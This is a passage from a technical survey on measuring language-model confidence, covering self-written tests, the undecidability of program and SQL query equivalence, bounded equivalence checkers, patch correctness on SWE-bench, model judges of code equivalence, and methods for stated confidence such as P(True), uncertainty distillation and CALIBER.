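| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.751 | 0.563 | 0.588 |
| Devstral Small | 0.764 | 0.532 | 0.673 |

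Self-written tests did best on average for every model. They also need only one program, so they took less than half as long as comparing the text of sampled programs (3.1 against 7.1 seconds per problem for Qwen3-14B on HumanEval). The evaluation didn't include grouping programs by their behaviour on the same inputs, which was the best way of grouping in the study by Wei and colleagues, so it doesn't show which of these two uses of execution is better.

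The share of tests a program passes is not the probability that it is correct. If a program fails three of its ten tests, either the program or the three expected outputs may be wrong. *Code Is More Than Text* acknowledges that such tests can also favour easy cases. A program that passes all ten may share a mistake with the tests.

Suppose a model is asked to count passengers over 60 and writes a program that includes passengers who are exactly 60. If it then writes a test with one 60-year-old and expects the answer 1, the program passes. If the test were based on a correct reading of the request, the expected answer would be 0 and the test would reveal the bug.

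This is more likely when the model writes the tests after the program. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that models often copied faults from existing code into the tests. Tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) warns that people can easily mistake a passing test suite for proof that the code is correct.

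In *Code Is More Than Text*, the prompt for the tests contains the request but not the program, so the model can't copy the tests directly from the program. Leaving out the program doesn't help if the model misinterprets the request the same way each time. In the earlier database example, a model that wrongly treats revoked approvals as valid would probably do so in both the query and its tests.

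Expected outputs from another source can expose such mistakes. Contest problems usually come with a few public examples, and Wei and colleagues combined these with agreement between programs. Their system debugged programs from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on the public examples for up to three rounds, then either accepted an answer from these two models or passed the problem to a larger one. When it based this decision on both agreement and the share of programs that passed the examples, 92% of the accepted answers passed the hidden tests, compared with 74% for agreement alone and 68% for the public examples alone. The system accepted answers to a similar number of problems in each case.

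## When equivalence cannot be decided, and when tests mislead

Running programs on a set of inputs shows whether they agree on those inputs. Users often care about stricter equivalence, such as whether programs agree on every possible input or queries agree on every possible database. No algorithm can decide such equivalence correctly for all outputs, so a checker must sometimes return a guess or "unknown".

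### What no algorithm can decide

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program M and input w, whether M ever stops when it runs on w. Equivalence is just as hard. Take two programs that receive a whole number n:

- P always returns 0.
- Q runs M on w for n steps. It returns 1 if M has stopped by then, and 0 otherwise.

Both programs always finish. If M never stops on w, Q returns 0 for every n, so it is equivalent to P. If M stops after k steps, Q returns 1 for every n ≥ k, so the two programs differ. An algorithm that could always decide whether P and Q are equivalent would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

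This example also shows how tests can mislead. If M stops after a billion steps, P and Q agree on every n below a billion. Trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually reveal the difference, but if there were no difference, the search would never end.

Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none have. The theorem therefore covers correctness on every input, and Valentin and colleagues cite it as their reason for asking about typical inputs instead. The limit applies to all algorithms, including language models, so a more capable model doesn't remove it.

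The theorem only rules out a method that is right about every pair of programs, and many pairs have easy proofs. It also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large. If two functions always finish and each take two 32-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and running both functions on all of them would show whether they are equivalent. But at a billion inputs per second, this would take about 585 years.

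Equivalence of database queries is also undecidable in general. A query with joins and negation can express any formula of first-order logic, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether such a formula is true in at least one finite structure. For any formula, we can write a query that returns a row if and only if the formula is true. That query is equivalent to one that never returns anything exactly when the formula is false in every finite database, so an algorithm for deciding query equivalence would contradict the theorem.

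For simpler queries, an algorithm exists. A conjunctive query joins tables and selects rows using equality conditions connected by AND, with no negation, OR or counting. Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977 that equivalence of these queries is decidable if duplicate rows don't matter. To check that query B returns every row that query A returns, build a tiny database with only the rows that A needs, and run B on it. Suppose A lists the accounts that have an approval, and B does the same but joins the approvals table twice:

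1. For A, the database has account 17 and one approval for it. B returns account 17 by using the same approval in both joins, so B always returns whatever A returns.
2. For B, the database has account 17 and two approvals for it. A returns account 17, so A always returns whatever B returns.

Two tests have proved that A and B agree on every database if duplicates are ignored. SQL keeps duplicates by default, so an account with two approvals appears twice in A's result and four times in B's. The method can be slow for large queries, because the problem is NP-complete. It doesn't cover the three queries for accounts without an approval, because they all involve negation.

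Equality between mathematical formulas can also be undecidable. Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether a one-variable formula is zero everywhere if the formula can contain rational numbers, π, ln 2, addition, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values, nested in any way. Two formulas f and g are equal exactly when f − g is zero everywhere, so no algorithm can always tell whether two such formulas are equal.

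### Where a few random tests are enough

Polynomials are much easier. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere. If we draw the value of each variable at random from a set of N numbers, then

probability that the polynomial evaluates to 0 ≤ d/N

With one variable, this holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the N numbers can give 0.

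Suppose the reference answer is (x + y)² and a model answers x² + xy + y². Their difference, xy, has degree 2, so if we compare the two expressions at x and y drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the chance of missing the difference is at most 2/100 = 0.02. The exact chance is 0.0199, because the test misses the difference only when x or y is 0. The chance that three independent draws all miss it is at most 0.02³, or 8 in a million.

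The lemma works because a nonzero polynomial can't be zero too often, but other nonzero functions can. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at every whole number, so testing it on whole numbers can't distinguish it from 0. Two programs can also agree on all inputs but one.

### Equal, different or unknown

A checker that never gives a wrong verdict needs three possible answers. It can prove that two outputs are equivalent, find an input on which they differ, or return "unknown". For SQL checkers, *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) similarly distinguishes between proofs of equivalence, counterexamples and bounded reasoning, which covers only databases up to a certain size.

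*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a bounded checker to compare two queries on databases with at most five rows per table. The checker represents the unknown values in each row as variables, translates both queries into constraints, and uses a solver to search for values that make the results differ. For example, if one query selects rows with an id above 1 and the other selects rows with an id above 2, the solver finds a row with the id 2. If no values make the results differ, the queries agree on every database within the limit.

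Two queries that return the same results on every small database may still differ on a larger one. For example, a query for accounts with at least six approvals and a query for accounts with at least seven both return nothing when the approvals table has at most five rows. In practice, small databases expose many differences. One account and one approval with a NULL account number are enough to make NOT IN and NOT EXISTS return different results. In the SpotIt experiments, raising the row limit from one to two exposed many more differences, while raising it beyond three added little.

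Whether two queries are equivalent also depends on what data the database allows. If its rules forbid NULL in the account number column, NOT IN and NOT EXISTS are equivalent. A checker that isn't given this rule would report a difference that can never occur.

Many systems don't report "unknown" as a separate result. Klopfenstein and colleagues count a pair of queries as matching if the checker runs out of time or doesn't support them, much as Sharma and David do for programs. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) takes the opposite approach. A model agent wrongly called two programs equivalent in six cases, and a formal verifier rejected all six claims. But in one example, the verifier rejected the claim only because the programs call functions with different names, so it would have rejected the claim even if those functions did the same thing.

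Counting "unknown" as "equivalent" causes false merges, and counting it as "different" causes false splits. A system can avoid both by reporting an interval.

### From "unknown" to an interval

Suppose a checker compares each of the four queries from the running example with the NOT EXISTS query, and the event is that a query returns the same rows on every database:

| Query | String probability | Checker's answer |
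|---|---|---|
| NOT EXISTS | 0.30 | equal (the same query) |
| LEFT JOIN | 0.25 | equal |
| NOT IN | 0.25 | unknown |
| Outdated flag | 0.20 | different |

The probability of the class then has two limits:

lower limit = total probability of the outputs proved equal = 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55

upper limit = 1 − total probability of the outputs proved different = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

If the checker later finds the database with a NULL, the class probability is exactly 0.55. If it establishes that the column can't contain NULL, the class probability is 0.80. The entropy over classes also has a range, from 0.50 if NOT IN joins the others to 1.00 if it forms its own class.

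When more than one pair is undecided, the limits for different classes can depend on one another. Suppose the checker has proved that queries A and C differ, but B might match either. B's probability then counts towards the upper limits for both A's class and C's class, although B can belong to only one of them.

This interval reflects only the equivalences the checker couldn't decide. If the probabilities are estimated from samples, each limit also has a sampling error. With 20 samples, the standard errors would be 0.11 for the lower limit of 0.55 and 0.09 for the upper limit of 0.80. More samples would reduce these errors, but only a proof or a counterexample can close the gap between the limits.

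### What agreement on tests shows

Tests can't prove equivalence in general, but random tests can put an upper bound on how often two programs differ, with each input weighted by how likely it is.

1. The chance that they agree on one random input is below 1 − e.
2. If we draw n inputs independently, the chance that they agree on all of them is below (1 − e)ⁿ.
3. For e = 0.01 and n = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495.

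So if the programs agree on 299 random inputs, we can rule out a difference rate above 1% at 95% confidence. The number of inputs needed rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Difference rate to rule out | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| above 10% | 29 | 44 |
| above 1% | 299 | 459 |
| above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| above 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number is close to 3/e. Here "95% confidence" means that a pair with a difference rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 95% of the pairs that pass are below the limit. If nearly all the pairs we test have difference rates above 1%, most of those that pass may too.

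Comparing many programs requires more tests, because each pair is another chance for two different programs to pass as equivalent. Ten programs form 45 pairs. With 677 test inputs, a pair that differs on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.05/45 chance of passing, which keeps the chance that any such pair passes below 5%.

A test result holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Suppose we generate random databases, and one in 10,000 has a NULL in the approvals table. If we test 299 of them, there is about a 97% chance that NOT IN and NOT EXISTS will agree on all 299. Nightly runs of the query, though, are not independent draws. Once someone enters a NULL, the NOT IN query returns nothing every night until somebody fixes the data.

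The inputs must also be new. If a developer has already used them to debug one of the programs, agreement on them is weak evidence that the programs agree on other inputs. The formula doesn't apply to a handwritten test suite, because the suite isn't a random sample. A well-chosen test can still reveal a rare difference that thousands of random inputs would miss.

In the polynomial example, a few tests are enough because the Schwartz–Zippel lemma guarantees that two different polynomials differ on at least 1 − d/N of the inputs. Programs have no such guarantee, and two that are not equivalent can differ on only one input in 2⁶⁴.

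### Queries that match by coincidence

Evaluations of text-to-SQL systems usually compare results on only one database. They report execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a human-written reference query. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the best published execution accuracy on BIRD's test set.

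Klopfenstein and colleagues checked how many of these matches are coincidences. They collected the answers of ten text-to-SQL systems to the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set, kept the queries that matched the reference on the official database, and searched for another database on which the two gave different results. Counting the queries that differed as wrong lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. CSC-SQL with the XiYanSQL model, which had ranked first, fell from 71.3% to 58.8%. It fell further, to 57.8% and fourth place, when the researchers also tested it on the databases that had exposed differences in other systems' queries. In total, 207 of its 1,094 matching queries (19%) differed from the reference on at least one database.

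A difference between two queries' results doesn't show which query is wrong. One question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query is meant to exclude both '-' and '+-', but its condition, "rnp != '-' OR '+-'", excludes only '-' because the database treats the text '+-' on its own as false. The generated query correctly excludes both values. The two queries return the same date on the official database only by coincidence.

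On 36 questions, all ten systems matched the reference on the official database but differed from it on another. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the reference was faulty in 31 cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the generated queries were wrong in only two. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that testing on one database causes many false merges, but it doesn't measure how many generated queries are wrong.

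On Spider 2.0, a harder set of questions, "unknown" answers leave GPT-5's accuracy uncertain. GPT-5 matched the reference on 57 of 135 questions, and the checker found differences for eight of these, which lowered the model's accuracy from 42.2% to 36.3%. But the checker supported only 29 of the 57 pairs (50.9%). If the other 28 also differed, only 21 matches would remain, for an accuracy of 15.6%. Based on the checker's results, the accuracy could be anywhere from 15.6% to 36.3%, and the checker tested even the 21 remaining matches only within limits on time and database size.

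Systems that answer questions have the same problem as evaluations. *VeriPIE* (2026) groups candidate queries by their results on the user's database, ranks the groups by size and adds a bounded check with a version of SpotIt. It also flags particular traps, such as using AVG(x) where the question gives the formula SUM(x)/COUNT(*). The two agree unless a value is missing. For the values 10, 20 and NULL, AVG ignores the NULL and gives 15, while the formula divides 30 by three rows and gives 10.

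### Patches that pass the tests

For software patches, the usual check is the project's own test suite. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a patch counts as a solution if certain tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates new tests to find inputs where a passing patch behaves differently from the developers' own.

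*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews the results for 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all of the developers' tests, not only those the benchmark uses, showed that 68 were wrong. The generated tests found differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all of the developers' tests.

Many of these differences may be harmless. When the researchers checked 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in this sample is therefore between 29% and 95%. A bug description often doesn't specify what should happen on every input, so the developers' patch may do something the description doesn't require.

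Stricter tests can cause false splits. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 problems, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed before (2,184 of 11,041). But for 53 problems, the new tests were overfitted and had to be corrected. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for existing tests that require more than the problem description does. On average, the 30 best systems solved 31% of the problems with such tests and 88% of the others. The gap remained above 50 percentage points among problems of similar difficulty. This suggests that some tests reject correct patches, but as the paper points out, a low success rate alone doesn't prove it.

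*Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that changing only the software that reads the test results altered the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### Mathematical answers in another form

Suppose a checker of mathematical answers compares a model's final answer, √(3 + 2√2), with the reference 1 + √2. The two are equal, because both are positive and (1 + √2)² = 1 + 2√2 + 2 = 3 + 2√2. A text comparison rejects the answer. An algebra program might also fail to simplify the difference to zero if it has no rule for nested roots. This failure leaves equality undecided, so a checker that treats it as proof that the answers differ wrongly separates two equal answers.

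Comparing decimal values would fix this example, since both are about 2.414214. But rounding can merge different numbers. For example, π and 355/113 are both 3.141593 to six decimal places. A safer design uses decimals to find clear differences, tries to prove equality in the remaining cases, and returns "unknown" if the proof fails.

An answer may have the same value as the correct one and still be wrong. If the task is to factorise x² − 1, repeating x² − 1 gives the right value for every x but doesn't answer the question. For such tasks, the correctness criterion has to include the form of the answer as well as its value.

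### Language models as judges of code

A language model can judge whether two programs are equivalent when nobody can run them or prove anything about them. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time. It recognised nearly all the inequivalent pairs but missed many equivalent ones whose code looked very different, especially in CUDA, a language for graphics processors.

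Newer models do much better on short programs. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on pairs of short Java methods, then made the task harder by chaining up to ten methods, so that each method's output became the next one's input. The models couldn't run the code.

| Study and model | Programs | Equivalent pairs recognised | Different pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
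| Li and colleagues, o3-mini | x86-64 assembly | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| | CUDA | 27.5% | 90.5% |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | single Java methods | 97.7% | 100% |
| | chains of ten methods | 45.8% | 98.8% |
| Fang and colleagues, Kimi K3 | single Java methods | 97.7% | 93.0% |
| | chains of ten methods | 51.3% | 94.0% |

Independent mistakes on the ten pairs don't explain the drop in accuracy on the long chains. If GPT-5.6 Sol recognised each equivalent pair independently with a probability of 0.977, it would recognise all ten 79% of the time, not 46%. Fang and colleagues report that the models answered "not equivalent" for equivalent programs more often as the chains grew longer. Errors in this direction are conservative, but they would split many equivalent programs into separate classes and make confidence too low.

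On harder problems, models can more often reject equivalent programs and accept non-equivalent ones. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested o4-mini on solutions to programming contests. Between the easiest and the hardest problems, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

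To see what this does to a class probability, suppose we estimate it as the share of sampled programs that the judge matches with the program shown to the user. Let a be the true share of equivalent programs:

measured share = a × (equivalent pairs accepted) + (1 − a) × (different pairs accepted)

| True share | Measured, easiest problems | Measured, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
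| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

On the hardest problems, the judge reduces a difference of 0.60 to about 0.13. Drawing more programs doesn't help, because the errors come from the judge. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates don't depend on which programs the model writes. If wrong programs often look like correct ones, the judge could do worse.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, measured both errors in the setting where they matter for confidence. For each task they drew one program at the most likely settings and ten more at temperature 1, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort all eleven into classes. They then checked the classes by running the programs:

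| Programs from | Classes containing a false merge | Programs falsely split from their class |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SQL | 3.3% | at most 45.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, SQL | 6.9% | at most 42.4% |

The SQL results are less reliable than the Python results because Bouchard and colleagues knew only whether each query passed or failed. Two wrong queries with different results both count as failures, so the table misses some false merges. Some of the splits it counts as false may also be correct. The judge was told to separate two SQL queries if their results could differ on any valid database, but the tests used only particular databases. A judge that separated NOT IN from NOT EXISTS would be following its instructions, but the table would count this as a false split. For Python, the judge was told to ignore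 small differences in edge cases.

Despite these errors, scores based on the judge's classes were better than any other method at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test set. Entailment models were much worse at judging code. For Python and SQL, they put all eleven outputs into one class more than 80% of the time.

The labels in these studies can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues examined 72 of o4-mini's repeated errors and attributed 17 to problems with the labels. Fang and colleagues took 852 pairs of Java methods that human reviewers had judged different, but two sets of tests, generated in different ways, both confirmed the difference for only 159. For the other pairs, either the reviewers were wrong or at least one set failed to reveal the difference.

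### Programs and tests that change their results

So far we have assumed that a program always returns the same output for the same input. Suppose instead that a function shuffles a list of three different items. Two runs on the same list return the same order only one time in six, so if we compared outputs, we would usually conclude that the function is not equivalent to itself.

Fixing the random seed makes each program repeatable, but two correct shuffling functions may use the random numbers differently and so return different orders. For such functions, a more useful event is that both have the same probability of returning any given order. Checking this requires many runs of each program, and a finite number of runs can only bound the difference between the two distributions.

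Some database queries have the same problem. If a query sorts patients by date of birth and returns the first one, it may return either of two patients born on the same day. Klopfenstein and colleagues give this as one reason their checker can report a difference that isn't real. They therefore ran both queries on every database the checker found, which confirmed between 93% and 96% of the differences.

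Programs that run several tasks at once can contain errors that appear only when the tasks run in a certain order. Li and colleagues took a CUDA program that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent to another, and removed an instruction that makes the tasks wait for one another. Without that instruction, one task may read data before another has finished writing it. The model still judged the two programs equivalent. A test could easily miss the error too, because the program may return the right result on most runs.

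Flaky tests can reject correct programs. Suppose a correct program has a 2% chance of failing each of 50 flaky tests, independently of the others. It passes all 50 only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Rerunning each failed test up to twice and accepting any pass would reduce these false alarms but also hide real errors. A program that returns a wrong result on 10% of its runs would pass at least one of three attempts 99.9% of the time.

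Before comparing programs, a checker can run each one several times on the same input to see whether its results vary. If they do, a single comparison on that input can't show whether two programs differ, so the checker should return "unknown" or compare how often each result occurs.

Model judges need the same precaution. When Sun and colleagues had o4-mini judge 900 pairs of programs three times each, its verdict changed between runs for 18% of them. A majority vote over several runs makes the verdict more stable, but it can't correct an error that the judge repeats. On 81 pairs, o4-mini was wrong in at least two of the three runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were also wrong on 24 of these.

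## Asking the model about a named event

Estimating a class probability requires deciding which outputs are equivalent, and that decision is sometimes wrong or impossible. The alternative is to describe the event in words and ask the model how likely it is, which avoids having to sample or group the other ways of giving the same answer.

### One token for the verdict

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had the model answer a question. In a second prompt, they repeated the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of the token for "true", which they call P(True), as the confidence. Many later studies divide it by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so if "true" has probability 0.56 and "false" 0.14, the confidence is 0.56/0.70 = 0.80.

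This avoids the competition between equivalent strings, because the verdict is a single token however the answer is worded.

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, and less so without them. More examples mainly improved calibration and did little to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers before asking whether the proposed answer was true also helped.

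The same paper defines a second event for each question, which is that the model will answer it correctly when sampled at temperature 1. The probability of this event is called P(IK), for "I know", and its true value is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The researchers trained an extra output layer to predict P(IK). The predictions were good on the kinds of task used in training but poorly calibrated on new ones.

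### Stated percentages

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted them to write the number. The simplest prompt asks for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". Another asks for four guesses with a probability for each, and the likeliest guess becomes the answer. The table gives the ECE:

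| Model and score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, true or false | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
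| GPT-4, stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence did better than agreement throughout, but its error also depended on how the model was asked. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess and then its probability in a separate message, the error on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340, although the event was the same.

Asking the model has mostly lost its advantage over agreement. In Wang and colleagues' tests on newer commercial models, held-out agreement was usually better calibrated.

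### The labels decide what the number tracks

Tian and colleagues asked the model whether a guess was correct. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judge whether each guess was equivalent to a reference answer, using GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human grader. The event they measured was therefore a particular grader accepting the answer.

The grader affects only how well calibrated the model's stated probability looks in an evaluation, but in training it changes the probability itself. If training penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the grader's label of 0 or 1, the probability that minimises the average penalty for a group of cases the model can't tell apart is the share labelled 1.

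Suppose the prompt asks whether a database query will return the right rows on every valid database. Of 100 similar queries, all return the right rows on the current database, but only 60 would do so on every valid one. With the same prompt, training pushes the model's stated confidence towards 1 if the labels come from running the queries on the current database, and towards 0.6 if they come from a reliable equivalence checker.

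### Training a model to state recalibrated frequencies

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, use a class probability to produce the training labels. Here is their method on a multiple-choice question, with invented numbers:

1. Sample 100 answers from the model.
2. Merge equivalent answers. A program extracts the chosen option and ignores punctuation and capital letters. Say 62 answers choose C, 30 choose B and 8 choose A.
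3. Recalibrate the shares with isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. If answers with a share near 0.62 are right 45% of the time on labelled questions, 0.62 becomes 0.45.
4. Convert the result into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The middle phrase covers 0.4 to 0.6, so the model trains on answer C followed by "medium confidence".

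After training, the model gives a single answer and a confidence in it, and needs no further samples. The third step changes the event from agreement to correctness.

The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and SocialIQA, which asks about social situations. These are the AUROC values:

| Model and questions | Stated, no training | True or false | Semantic clustering, 20 samples | Uncertainty distillation |
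|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.550 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.505 | 0.601 | 0.784 |
| Ministral 8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Ministral 8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.491 | 0.603 | 0.632 |

Before training, Llama's stated confidence on SocialIQA was almost unrelated to its accuracy. Its answers were right 68.4% of the time in the lowest confidence category and 65.1% in the highest. After training, 83.3% of the answers with high or very high confidence were right.

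Without the recalibration step, the AUROC for Llama on SocialIQA was only 0.680. The recalibration function never decreases, so it can't have raised the AUROC by reversing the order of any two cases. A likely reason for the difference is the conversion to five phrases. If most raw shares are above 0.8, nearly every training example is labeled "very high confidence", and the model has little to learn from.

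The training can also lower accuracy. Llama answered 53.2% of the MMLU questions correctly after training, compared with 61.3% when only prompted for an answer and a confidence. This may be partly because the training data include some wrong answers, labelled with their lower confidence. In a separate test on a small T5 model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question instead of none raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

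Merging answers is easy when they are options on a list. For open answers, false merges and false splits in the second step would end up in the training labels. Recalibration could correct their average effect but not the errors on particular questions.

### Before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts to reason or after it has answered. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to do both in one response, with a different target for each number. The target for the confidence stated before reasoning is the policy's success rate on the prompt, where the policy is the current model together with its sampling settings. The target for the confidence stated after answering is whether the answer it just gave is correct.

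Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and six attempts are right:

| Attempts | Target before reasoning | Target after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| the six correct ones | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1 |
| the two wrong ones | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 |

The reward for a stated confidence p is 1 − (p − t)², where t is the target. Two targets are correct at different times. Before an attempt, the target is the estimated chance of success, which is 0.75 here. Afterwards, it is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong.

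After answering, the model usually can't be certain whether its answer is correct, so a calibrated confidence will often lie between 0 and 1. Suppose six of eight attempts are correct, and each attempt ends with a check that succeeds in five of the correct attempts and one of the two wrong ones. The confidence should then be 5/6 = 0.83 if the check succeeds and 1/2 if it fails. The average over the eight attempts is (6 × 5/6 + 2 × 1/2)/8 = 0.75, the same as the confidence before reasoning. But the confidences after the check have a better Brier score, 0.167 against 0.188, because they depend on the result of the check.

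Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped. In principle, only one half of the swap changes the best number to state. If the number before reasoning is trained on individual outcomes, its average squared error over the eight attempts is

average of (p − cᵢ)² = (p − 0.75)² + 0.1875

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The best p is still 0.75, although the training signal is noisier. If the number after the answer is trained on the success rate, however, the best p is 0.75 for every attempt, and the model gains nothing by using the check.

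The experiments used models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, trained on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The evaluation covers only the number stated after the answer, so it provides no direct evidence about the calibration of the earlier one. The table gives its ECE:

| Test questions | 7B, CALIBER | 7B, swapped | 30B, CALIBER | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (maths, as in training) | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
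| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matching the target to the position gave a lower error in seven of eight comparisons. The effect on ranking was smaller, with AUROC changing by at most 0.06 and getting worse in two of the eight. On the maths problems, CALIBER also had a lower ECE than every method that trains a single confidence. For the 7B model, the best of those methods had an ECE of 0.059. For the 30B model, a method that states confidence only before reasoning came close, with an ECE of 0.023. However, its AUROC was 0.508, so it separated right answers from wrong ones little better than a constant forecast would.

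The training carried over poorly to SimpleQA. Both models remained badly calibrated there and answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Reasoning changed the stated confidence only slightly. Outside maths, it raised the 7B model's confidence by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when the answer was wrong.

### A number that ignores the answer

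A model asked about its answer may give a number that reflects only how hard the question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the usual measures can miss this. Each simulated question has a success rate p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ten answers that are each correct with probability p. Every answer is given confidence p, regardless of its content.

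Even so, this confidence is almost perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6, and its AUROC is 0.83.

Xia and colleagues therefore add two measures. Stability is 1 minus the typical spread of confidence among answers with the same meaning. Sensitivity measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. They sampled ten answers per question from 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, and had GPT-4o group the answers. The table gives averages over the models on two of the four question sets:

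| Score | Stability, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | Stability, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| True or false | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| String probability | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(IK), from the question alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence barely changed when the meaning of the answer did, so it is closer to P(IK) than to P(True). High sensitivity isn't always good. Confidence may rightly be near zero for two different wrong answers, and random numbers scored 0.18 on sensitivity in the simulation. But their stability was only 0.72, far below that of the true-or-false method.

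Stated confidence also changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions, with a typical spread of 0.01 to 0.02 across ten versions. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Tian and colleagues, whose prompts changed parts of the procedure, such as the number of guesses, while these rewordings were minor. Confidence that is always high will also be steady, even if it is poorly calibrated. On PopQA, the ECE was 0.61 for stated confidence and 0.33 for the true-or-false method.

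### Comparisons with phrase probabilities and agreement

When the possible answers are known in advance, we can add up the probabilities of phrases that express the same answer instead of asking the model for a percentage. In a medical example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model may give "urgent review" probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, and 0.20 and 0.40 under another. The total for the urgent class is 0.60 both times. Dixon then recalibrates such totals, because 0.60 is how likely the model is to use those phrases, which may differ from how likely the patient's condition is to be urgent.

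Dixon compared the two approaches on 200 short market commentaries, each with four possible readings: "risk-on", "mixed", "risk-off" and "unsure". The most likely reading matched a manually audited reference for 88.5% of the texts with phrase probabilities and 81.5% with printed percentages, a difference of 7 points (95% interval 1 to 13). The phrase probabilities also had a Brier score 0.144 lower, partly because their most likely reading was right more often. This was one small test in one field, and it judged readings by what the evidence supported, not by what the market did next.

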